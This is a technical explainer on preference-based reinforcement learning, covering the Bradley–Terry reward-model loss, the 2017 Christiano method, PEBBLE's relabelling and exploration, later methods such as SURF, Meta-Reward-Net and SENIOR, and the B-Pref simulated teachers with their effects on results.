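# Preference-based reinforcement learning with simulated comparisons: query selection, priors and reward recovery

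## How does an agent learn a reward function from comparisons?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task from judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. Standard reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, a rule that turns each moment of behaviour into a number, which a programmer has to write. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, whose reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings. A simplified rule is easier to write, but an agent may maximise it without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences*, also gives this danger as the motive.

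In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. The learner fits a reward function to the answers and trains the agent on it. The teacher can be a person, but in most experiments it is a program that computes its answers from a reward function the learner never sees, so that researchers can check afterwards what the agent learned.

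### Rewards, segments and labels

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state *s* (for a simulated walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints) and the agent takes an action *a* (the torques it applies at those joints). The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A reward function *r* assigns a number to each state and action. The return is the total reward over time, and most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

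$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. The algorithm needs a reward at every step, over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than any person could supply by hand.

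In the preference-based setting, the learner has no access to *r* and learns from a teacher's comparisons of segments. A segment σ is a short run of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), …, (s₍ₖ₋₁₎, a₍ₖ₋₁₎). A query is a pair of segments, and a label is the teacher's answer. The learner stores each label as a pair of weights μ: (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) if the two are equally good. In the 2017 experiments, segments lasted between one and two seconds, and a human teacher could also answer "can't tell", in which case the learner left the query out of its data.

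Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to compare consistently, even though a score carries the size of a difference as well as its direction. They also tested the choice without people, using a program that gave the learner the exact total reward of each clip. The reward function learned to predict those totals by minimising squared error. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than these exact scores. The researchers thought the likely reason was that reward totals vary a great deal in scale, which makes them hard to predict, while comparisons require predicting only which clip is better. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards and so in effect predicted only the sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. This was one experiment with one way of fitting scores, and a regression on rescaled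 totals might have narrowed the gap, but it suggests that comparisons have an advantage besides being easier for people.

### From a label to a loss

The function that the learner fits is the reward model, written r̂. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the project, called it the "reward predictor". It is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs one number. The labels do not contain any such numbers, so the learner needs an assumption that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952: the log-odds that the teacher prefers one segment to the other equal the difference between their summed rewards, times a constant. In probabilities,

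$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

The constant β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows the teacher's choices follow the rewards more closely. Christiano and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The gap between two segments' summed rewards gives the probability that the teacher picks one over the other, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The sum has no discount factor, so in this model the teacher is indifferent to when in a segment the rewards occur.

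*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, notes that the formula assumes a teacher whose choices are random in a particular way. If a teacher's errors follow another pattern, the learner could estimate the reward function poorly.

Fitting the model is then a problem of binary classification. The learner adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over its set *D* of labelled queries:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{D}\left[\mu(1)\ln \hat p + \mu(2)\ln(1-\hat p)\right]$$

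where p̂ is the probability, from the Bradley–Terry formula, that the teacher prefers the first segment of a query.

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 3 over the first segment and 1 over the second. With β = 1, the difference of 2 gives a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that the teacher prefers the first segment. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the teacher prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.12, about 2.13. If the teacher declares a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13, which the learner could reduce to 0.69 by making the sums equal.

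The same numbers determine the size of the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in sums is the predicted probability minus μ(1), which is −0.12 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.88 when it does not. A surprising label therefore produces a correction about seven times as large as an expected one. Because the label applies to the whole segment, every step in the segment receives the same correction. The model can separate the steps that led to the preference from the others only over many queries, in which the same kinds of step appear alongside different ones.

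Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and leaves every prediction unchanged. When the teacher makes no errors, comparisons don't determine the scale either. Once the model ranks every clear preference correctly and gives equal sums to every tie, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further without changing any ranking. The learner therefore has to set the zero point and the scale by convention.

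### The 2017 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues used this loss to build a reinforcement learning system in which both the policy and the reward model are deep neural networks. Three processes run at the same time and pass data in a loop.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces long runs of behaviour. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to maximise the rewards that r̂ predicts.
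2. A second process cuts segments out of those runs, pairs them up, and sends some of the pairs to the teacher.
3. A third process fits r̂ to all the labels that have come in, and hands the updated reward model back to the first.

The loop changes the reward function while the agent is learning from it. This could cause problems for an algorithm that relies on old reward estimates, so the researchers preferred policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards before. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games, mostly with settings that already worked for ordinary tasks. For TRPO, they retuned the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for randomness in the policy, because an agent that stops exploring too early cannot adapt to a changing reward.

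The reward model is an ensemble of networks, three in most of the experiments. Each network trains on its own bootstrap sample, which the learner creates by drawing *n* queries at random with replacement from a database of *n* labelled queries. Some queries therefore appear more than once and others not at all, so the networks differ somewhat, most of all where the labels provide little information. The learner normalises each network's output separately before averaging, so that no network dominates because its outputs are larger. It also rescales the reward that reaches the agent to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation (1 for the robots, 0.05 for Atari), because the labels do not determine the reward's mean or scale.

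A neural network trained on only a few hundred labels can easily overfit. For each network, the learner holds back 1/e of the data (about 37 per cent) as a validation set. It then tunes the strength of an ℓ₂ penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, so that the validation loss stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A lower ratio suggests that the penalty is too strong and the network is learning less than it could, and a higher one suggests that the network is memorising labels. On some tasks the researchers also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

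The learner modifies the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the teacher answers uniformly at random. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between two segments grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. In the example above, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.84. The change matters more when the difference is large. If the sums differ by 10, a contrary label gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and that loss grows without limit as the difference grows. With the assumed random answers, predictions stay between 0.05 and 0.95 and no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss, which limits how far one mistake can shift the model. None of the published ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) isolates this assumption, so its contribution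 is unknown.

To pick queries, the learner draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predicted preferences vary most. Christiano and colleagues specify in the NeurIPS conference version of their paper that the candidates come from the agent's latest behaviour. They describe the rule as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking queries at random.

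Labels are collected on a schedule. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all labels concern the behaviour of an untrained, randomly initialised policy, which gives the reward model something to start from. The query rate then falls during training, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. On Atari, the first 500 labels concern an untrained policy, and the reward model trains on them for 200 passes before the agent starts to learn. This lowers the risk that the agent settles irreversibly into bad habits under an untrained reward model. The Atari reward model also keeps only the latest 3,000 labels in its training buffer, so that old labels don't swamp the new ones, which describe the agent's current behaviour. Queries have to continue during training. With early labels only, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score.

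### Results with simulated labels

The researchers ran the system with human teachers and with a simulated teacher that never erred. The simulated teacher added up the true reward over each of two segments and chose the one with the larger sum, or declared a tie if the sums were equal. The learner's assumption that 10 per cent of answers were random was false for this teacher, and so was the Bradley–Terry model, under which even a careful teacher is sometimes wrong about close pairs.

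Before the test, they removed several cues from which the agent could have learned about the task without any labels. In many standard environments an episode ends when the robot falls over, which is enough to teach an agent that falling is bad. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to discover through comparisons. On Atari they blacked out the on-screen score and stopped signalling lost lives and the end of a game. They also dropped the robots' usual penalty for large torques, because a human watching a video cannot see torque.

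The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, Pendulum and Double-pendulum. In most tasks the robot has to move to the right, in the two pendulum tasks it has to keep a pole upright, and in Reacher an arm has to touch a target. The true rewards are second-degree polynomials of what the agent observes, so a reward model with two layers of 64 units was more flexible than these tasks needed. The researchers wanted an architecture that would also work for more complex rewards.

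Christiano and colleagues tried query budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400 and averaged five runs of each. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable and varied more from run to run. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, who suggested that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning that it tends to give credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the agent is rewarded earlier. The conference version adds another possible explanation, that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus differed slightly between the two conditions. No experiment in the paper tests which explanation is correct.

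Atari was harder, and the researchers used thousands of labels where the robots had needed hundreds. The reward model takes the last four frames as input, each an image of 84 by 84 pixels. On BeamRider and Pong, agents with 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level but took longer. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they improved a good deal, often passing the first level of SpaceInvaders and scoring 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. In Enduro, a racing game, random exploration rarely gets the car past another car, so agents struggled with both the true reward and simulated labels.

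One difference between the two sets of tasks is that some of the games have sparse rewards. Two clips from these games often both contain zero reward, so the simulated teacher can only label them a tie. Such ties never made up a large majority of the labels, and the researchers argue that ties are still informative if they are not too common.

The system reduced how much of the agent's behaviour the teacher had to watch. With 5,500 queries, the number used in the Atari ablations, the teacher compares two 25-step segments at a time and sees at most 275,000 steps in total. A full Atari run lasts 50 million steps, so the teacher sees about half of one per cent of it, and the reward model estimates the reward for the rest. On most tasks, human labels gave results similar to or somewhat worse than those from simulated labels, and on a few they gave better results.

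Later researchers tried to reduce both the shortfall on Atari and the number of labels needed. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations in 2018. The agent first trained on the demonstrations, and the learner then reused them as comparisons, assuming that a human's play is always preferable to the agent's. Others looked at the reinforcement-learning algorithm. TRPO and A2C are on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience and discard anything older.

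### Forerunners, and what a simulated teacher makes possible

The 2017 system scaled up a scheme that had been used for some years in much smaller settings. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, where an expert can recognise good group behaviour but can hardly demonstrate what each robot should do. The robot ran a policy from start to finish, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a ranking algorithm fitted a linear score to the share of time the robot had spent in each of its sensor-and-motor states. In a maze, this method needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, against 140 when the search relied on the expert's preferences directly. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the linear score and improved the choice of what to demonstrate next. On two small control problems, it needed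 about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that begin in the same state, and inferred a target policy from the answers where others inferred a reward or a score. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but let them begin in different states, because a learner can arrange a common starting state only if it can reset the environment at will. Compared with the work on whole demonstrations, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

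In all of these earlier experiments, a program simulated the expert. Akrour and colleagues did this so that their results would be reproducible. Wilson and colleagues built an automated expert around a hand-designed policy and used the environment's reward only to evaluate what the learner had found. Experiments with a human teacher often have no such reward for evaluation. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 human labels, they had no backflip reward and could only judge the result by watching videos.

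A simulated teacher answers from a reward function that the researchers know, so they can measure the true reward a trained policy earns and compare it with that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. They can also compare the reward model with the true reward on any states and actions. Because simulated labels take almost no effort to produce, researchers can repeat the experiment several times. The 2017 curves for simulated labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, while each curve for human labels shows a single run.

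The 2017 results are based on the total reward that the agents earned, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model. For example, if better shaping explains the slight lead of the robots trained with 1,400 labels, the reward model helped them because it differed from the true reward. An agent can therefore do well with a reward model that does not closely match the true reward, and finding out how closely they match requires comparing the two functions directly.

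## How does PEBBLE reduce the number of comparisons needed?

PEBBLE is a preference-based algorithm that reuses the agent's old experience and lets the agent explore before the teacher answers any query. It addresses a weakness of the 2017 method, whose on-policy algorithms discard old experience. Discarding it did keep those algorithms from learning from outdated rewards, because a recent version of the reward model had scored all the experience they used.

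The drawback is that the agent needs a lot of experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue that this inefficiency also increases the number of labels needed. One likely reason is that queries have to continue while the policy improves. If it improves slowly, the teacher answers many queries about mediocre behaviour that the agent will later abandon.

### Why old rewards mislead the learner

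Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer, a store of transitions. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and it can serve in many updates. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm from 2018. SAC trains a critic *Q*(*s*, *a*), a network that estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The critic minimises a squared error over random batches from the buffer *B*:

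$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim B}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

Here V̄(*s*′) is the estimated value of the next state, including a bonus for randomness in the policy. SAC then shifts the policy towards actions with a high *Q*, again with a bonus for randomness.

The *r* in this formula is the reward the model predicted when the agent stored the transition. Once new labels change the reward model, the older stored rewards are out of date, and the critic is fitting a mixture of several past reward functions. V̄ also carries the error back to the states that lead to those with outdated rewards.

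### Exploration before the first query

At the start of training, an agent acts at random. Its clips cover few states and show little coherent behaviour, so a teacher's choice between two of them gives little information about the task. PEBBLE therefore begins with an exploration phase (10,000 steps in the experiments) in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

The aim is a high entropy of visited states, −𝔼[log *p*(*s*)], where *p* is the density of visits. The learner cannot easily estimate *p* when a state has many dimensions, so it uses distances between states instead. Suppose the *k*-th nearest of *N* visited states lies at distance *d* from *s*. A ball of radius *d* around *s* then holds about *k* of the *N* states, and in *q* dimensions its volume grows as *d* to the power *q*. The density is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*d*<sup>*q*</sup>, and −log *p*(*s*)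 equals *q* log *d* plus a constant. Without the constants, this gives the exploration reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where *s*ᵏ is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *s* in the replay buffer. A state whose *k*-th neighbour is 1 unit away earns 2.3 more than a state whose *k*-th neighbour is 0.1 away. As the agent returns to a region, the neighbours there get closer and the reward falls, which pushes the agent elsewhere. The learner also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

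### Querying, fitting and relabelling

After exploration, the learner alternated between short sessions of queries and long stretches of ordinary training. On two of the simulated robots, Walker and Cheetah, it had a budget of 1,400 queries and asked the teacher 140 every 20,000 steps, so the budget lasted ten sessions. By default, it chose pairs of segments whose predicted preference was closest to even. It fitted the reward model with the same cross-entropy loss as the 2017 method, again with an ensemble of three networks. A final tanh function kept each network's output between −1 and 1, which limited the scale of the reward, something errorless comparisons don't determine.

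After each update of the reward model, PEBBLE relabels the whole replay buffer: it runs the new model over every stored transition and overwrites the old reward. To see what this changes, suppose that a learner has never relabelled its buffer, which holds these three transitions from a walking robot (the numbers are invented):

| Transition | Stored reward | Reward after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
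| standing, leans forward, now leaning | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| leaning, dives, now on the floor | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| leaning, takes a step, now walking | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first transition comes from the exploration phase, so its stored reward measures novelty, not walking. The other two have rewards from an early reward model, which was fitted to labels that favoured fast forward movement and included no falls. In the next session the teacher prefers clips with steps to clips with falls, and the updated model reverses the order of those two rewards.

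Without relabelling, the critic would learn a value of 0.9 for diving and 0.1 for stepping (ignoring later rewards), and the policy would dive. New experience would correct this only slowly. If the buffer held nine old dives labelled 0.9 and one new dive labelled −0.7, the critic would minimise its squared error by predicting their average, 0.74, and diving would still look better than stepping. With relabelling, all ten dives have a reward of −0.7. The critic still reflects the old reward at first, but every later batch moves it towards the new one.

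Relabelling requires no new preference labels or environment steps. It also lets the agent reuse transitions from the exploration phase as training data for the task, once the reward model has assigned them rewards.

### Results against the 2017 method

Lee and colleagues re-implemented the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm, and called it Preference PPO. They kept the original reward learning and chose queries by ensemble disagreement. An error-free simulated teacher answered all queries in the benchmark experiments, and each result is the average of ten runs.

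Three of the tasks, Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 queries, and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. Because SAC and PPO differ in strength, PEBBLE is best compared with SAC trained on the true reward, and Preference PPO with PPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO even with 2,100.

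The other six tasks came from Meta-world, a benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and so on. PEBBLE again matched SAC with the true reward and beat Preference PPO on every task. It used far more labels on these tasks, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 on four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 on the two hardest, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. This may be partly because the segments were only 10 steps long, compared with 50 in the Control Suite.

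PEBBLE needed fewer labels only in comparison with Preference PPO, a re-implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. In their own experiments on simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues had needed no more labels than PEBBLE did in the Control Suite. Their 2017 tasks were different and mostly simpler, so these figures alone do not show which method needs fewer labels. PEBBLE also differed from Preference PPO in several ways at once, including its rule for choosing queries.

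In an ablation on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries, relabelling brought a large improvement, and adding exploration before the first query then improved both the speed of learning and the final result. The researchers think exploration helped because labels about diverse behaviour produce a better-shaped reward, but the exploration data could also have helped the critic directly. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO, which cannot reuse old transitions, also improved results on Quadruped and Walker, so reuse of the data cannot be the whole explanation. The agent may have benefited from better first queries or from starting with a more capable policy.

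On the same task, the agent also learned more from labels on longer segments than from labels on single steps. In short trials with human trainers, PEBBLE learned new behaviours with 50 to 200 queries.

### SURF

PEBBLE fits its reward model only to labelled pairs, although the replay buffer can supply an almost unlimited number of unlabelled ones. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use these pairs as well. Their method, built on PEBBLE, lets the current reward model predict which segment of an unlabelled pair the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold τ, the learner treats the prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label. With ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one pair and μ̂ for the pseudo-label, the learner minimises

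$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\left[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\hat\mu)\cdot \mathbb{1}(\hat P_{\max} > \tau)\right]$$

where P̂<sub>max</sub> is the predicted probability of the preferred segment and λ, set to 1, weighs the second term. The threshold was 0.99 on some tasks and 0.999 on others. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a probability of 0.99 requires the summed rewards to differ by ln 99, or 4.6, which is less than 0.1 per step over 50 steps.

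A pseudo-label on an unchanged pair produces only a small correction, because the prediction is already within 0.01 of the label. These corrections increase the model's confidence where it is already high, over a much larger set of pairs. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, they reinforce the mistake. Performance fell when Park and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.95.

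SURF's second component, temporal cropping, creates variants of each pair. The learner stores segments of 60 steps and crops both segments in a pair to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, with independent starting points. The lengths have to match because the model compares the segments' summed predicted rewards. The label stays the same, on the assumption that a teacher would still prefer the same segment after a small shift. This assumption can fail when the two segments are nearly equal in quality, since cropping may remove the steps that decided the label.

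Park and colleagues ran PEBBLE and SURF with the same number of queries, five runs each, on six Meta-world tasks and three Control Suite tasks. SURF did better throughout and matched SAC trained on the true reward on four of the Meta-world tasks. On Walker-walk with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gain was greatest with 50 or 100 queries.

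On Window Open, SURF matched SAC with 400 queries, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500 in its original paper. These counts overstate the saving in feedback because SURF's segments were 60 steps long and PEBBLE's were 10, so the teacher judged about 48,000 steps of behaviour for SURF and 50,000 for PEBBLE. The stronger evidence for SURF is the run in which PEBBLE also had 400 queries and longer segments, and still ended far below SAC.

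### Meta-Reward-Net

PEBBLE and SURF train the reward model only to predict labels. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also evaluates the reward model by whether the critic, after learning from its rewards, ranks the labelled segments correctly.

To compute the critic's ranking, they replace the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the critic's value for the first state and action of each segment:

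$$P_Q[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0)}{\exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0) + \exp Q(s^2_0, a^2_0)}$$

The reward model does not appear in this formula, so the learner has to link the two networks.

1. It makes a copy of the critic and trains the copy for one step on rewards from the current reward model.
2. It measures the copy's cross-entropy loss on the labelled pairs.
3. It differentiates that loss back through the training step to the reward model. If a higher value for some state and action would have lowered the loss, the reward there goes up, and in the opposite case it goes down.
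4. It discards the copy and trains the real critic and the policy on the revised rewards.

The learner repeats this procedure every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, and also fits the reward model to the labels in the usual way. The critic's ranking only approximates the teacher's, because a label covers the 50 or so steps in the clip, whereas *Q* estimates discounted rewards far beyond them, under the current policy rather than the one that produced the clip.

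Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net on the same nine tasks as SURF, with ten runs and mostly small budgets: 100 queries on four tasks, 700 on Quadruped, 1,000 on two tasks, 4,000 on Sweep Into and 10,000 on Hammer. Meta-Reward-Net beat PEBBLE and SURF by a wide margin, although on Meta-world every preference-based method did worse than SAC with the true reward. When they varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 queries on Walker and Door Open, the gap between the methods narrowed as labels increased. SURF earned almost the same return as PEBBLE on the Control Suite tasks, which weakens the case for SURF.

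There is less evidence that Meta-Reward-Net works by making the critic more accurate than that it improves performance. If it does work this way, its critic's error should be clearly lower than PEBBLE's. The mean squared error on Walker was 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.10 for Meta-Reward-Net, and on Door Open it was 0.52 and 0.48. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

### PEBBLE as a base method in 2025 and 2026

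Researchers still build on PEBBLE's exploration phase and relabelling. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) presents a method for using prior knowledge about a task, built mainly on PEBBLE with SAC, with other versions built on SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. *PB²* (2025) uses PEBBLE as one of the baselines for a method that trains a population of agents.

Newer methods beat PEBBLE with the same number of queries. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on six Meta-world tasks, using 250 queries on four tasks and 1,000 on two. All the methods used PEBBLE's exploration phase, and a simulated teacher labelled the queries. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, with five runs per task. RUNE adds a reward for exploring where the reward models disagree, and QPA draws its queries from recent behaviour.

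| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 50% | 54% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| RUNE with Meta-Reward-Net | 59% | 70% |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR with Meta-Reward-Net | 88% | 97% |

SENIOR selects pairs of clips in which the robot's hand clearly moves, and moves in different directions. It also rewards the agent for visiting states that are common in the preference data but that the agent has seldom reached. In an ablation on top of Meta-Reward-Net, each part helped on its own. On Door Lock, the full method came close to 100 per cent success with 250 queries, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

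Ni and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and reported the best of three settings for SENIOR's exploration reward, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. SENIOR also relies on the position of the robot's hand, so it suits manipulation better than walking. In the same table, Meta-Reward-Net averages only one point above PEBBLE, which weakens the claims made for it. It did better than PEBBLE on Window Open (44 per cent against 20) and Handle Press, but worse on Door Lock and Door Open.

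Another way to save experience is to plan with a learned model of the environment. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains ensembles that predict rewards, long-run values and the next state. Before each action, its planner simulates many possible futures and picks the one with the best combination of predicted return and uncertainty, so the agent also seeks out situations that its models predict poorly. Once the query budget runs out, an ordinary learned policy takes over. On most of the paper's Meta-world tasks, the agent succeeded earlier than agents trained with model-free methods, the family that includes PEBBLE. The reported saving is in steps of experience, whereas SENIOR's advantage was a higher success rate with the same number of labels.

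## How is the human simulated, and what do simulated errors do?

The 2017 method and PEBBLE learned from simulated teachers that never made a mistake. But people press the wrong key, guess when two clips look equally good, and may remember the end of a clip better than its start. *B-Pref* (2021) includes simulated teachers that have faults like these, so researchers can measure how much each fault harms the learner.

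### Six teachers from one program

The benchmark's simulated teacher is a single program with five settings. It receives two segments of *H* steps each, looks up their true rewards, and goes through four stages.

1. If both segments' summed rewards fall below a skip threshold, it discards the query, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a tie threshold, it declares a tie.
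3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from a Bradley–Terry model with rationality constant β and discount γ.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of that preference.

The third step uses the usual Bradley–Terry formula, except that a weighted sum replaces each segment's summed reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The last step of a segment has full weight, and if γ is below 1, earlier steps count for less. (The discount in an agent's return does the opposite and shrinks later rewards.)

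The benchmark uses six versions of this program as teachers. The errorless one has β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at 0, and each of the others changes one setting. The table shows their answers to a query about two three-step segments, the first with rewards (2.2, 0, 0) and the second with rewards (0, 0, 2). The two thresholds are invented for the example.

| Teacher | Name in the benchmark | Changed setting | Answer |
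|---|---|---|---|
| Errorless | Oracle | none | first segment |
| Noisy | Stoc | β = 1 | first, with probability 0.55 |
| Mistaken | Mistake | ε = 0.1 | first, with probability 0.9 |
| Short-sighted | Myopic | γ = 0.9 | second segment |
| Tie-giving | Equal | tie threshold 0.5 | tie |
| Skipping | Skip | skip threshold 3 | no label |

The sums are 2.2 and 2, so the errorless teacher picks the first segment. The noisy teacher picks it with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.2</sup>), or 0.55, where 0.2 is the difference between the sums. The short-sighted teacher multiplies the early reward of 2.2 by 0.9², which gives 1.78. This is less than the 2 at the end of the other segment, so it picks that one. On a segment of 50 steps, the same γ of 0.9 puts about 65 per cent of the weight on the last ten steps.

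In the experiments, both thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each equals a tenth of the average reward that the current policy earns over the length of a segment. If an agent earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 25 per 50-step segment on average, so each threshold is 2.5.

The noisy teacher errs mostly on pairs where the choice matters little. It is wrong 45 per cent of the time when the gap between the two reward sums is 0.2, but less than 1 per cent of the time when the gap is 5. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the units of the reward, which differ between tasks, so β = 1 can produce more errors in one task than in another.

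### What the errors did to PEBBLE

*B-Pref* measures performance by normalised return, the average true return of an agent trained on preferences divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. A value of 1 means that the two agents performed equally well. On Meta-world tasks, it uses the success rate instead. The researchers tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO, the re-implementation of the 2017 method, on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs per condition. Both methods used the exploration phase and chose queries by ensemble disagreement.

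PEBBLE did better in most conditions, especially with the robot arm. Wrong labels did the most harm. Both methods often performed poorly with the teachers that made mistakes or gave noisy answers, but performed well with those that made no errors, declared ties or skipped queries.

Results with the noisy teacher are poor even though it chooses exactly as the learner's Bradley–Terry model assumes. Modelling the noise correctly does not remove it from the labels. This teacher's label on a close pair is little better than random, and ensemble disagreement tends to pick close pairs.

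Random flips also harm the learner because labels that the reward model gives a low probability produce the largest corrections. When the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9, one flipped label cancels nine correct ones. A neural network trained on few labels can reduce its loss by memorising the wrong label, which distorts its rewards for similar behaviour.

On Quadruped, the agents learned more from the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs than from the errorless teacher. A tie shows that two segments are close in reward, which an ordinary label can't show. The errorless teacher gives the same label whether the first segment is better by 0.2 or by 20, and in both cases the loss pushes the model's predicted reward sums for the two segments apart. If the teacher declares a tie on the close pair, the loss pulls those sums together.

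Ties also provide more information in combination. Suppose the tie threshold is 0.5 and the teacher calls A and B a tie, calls B and C a tie, and prefers A to C. A's sum must then exceed C's by at least 0.5 but less than 1, whereas errorless labels on the same three pairs would reveal only the order. The learner does not know the threshold, so it learns the size of this gap only in relation to others. Skips may help for a similar reason, because they may keep the reward model from exaggerating small differences between two bad clips. The benchmark's experiments did not test either explanation.

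A later repetition only partly supports the finding. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net with four of the teachers, five times each. The table shows average returns for Walker and Quadruped, where the maximum is 1,000, and success rates for Hammer.

| Task and method | Errorless | Tie-giving | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
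| Walker, Meta-Reward-Net | 914 | 943 | 920 | 882 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Quadruped, Meta-Reward-Net | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| Hammer, PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Hammer, Meta-Reward-Net | 67% | 44% | 52% | 42% |

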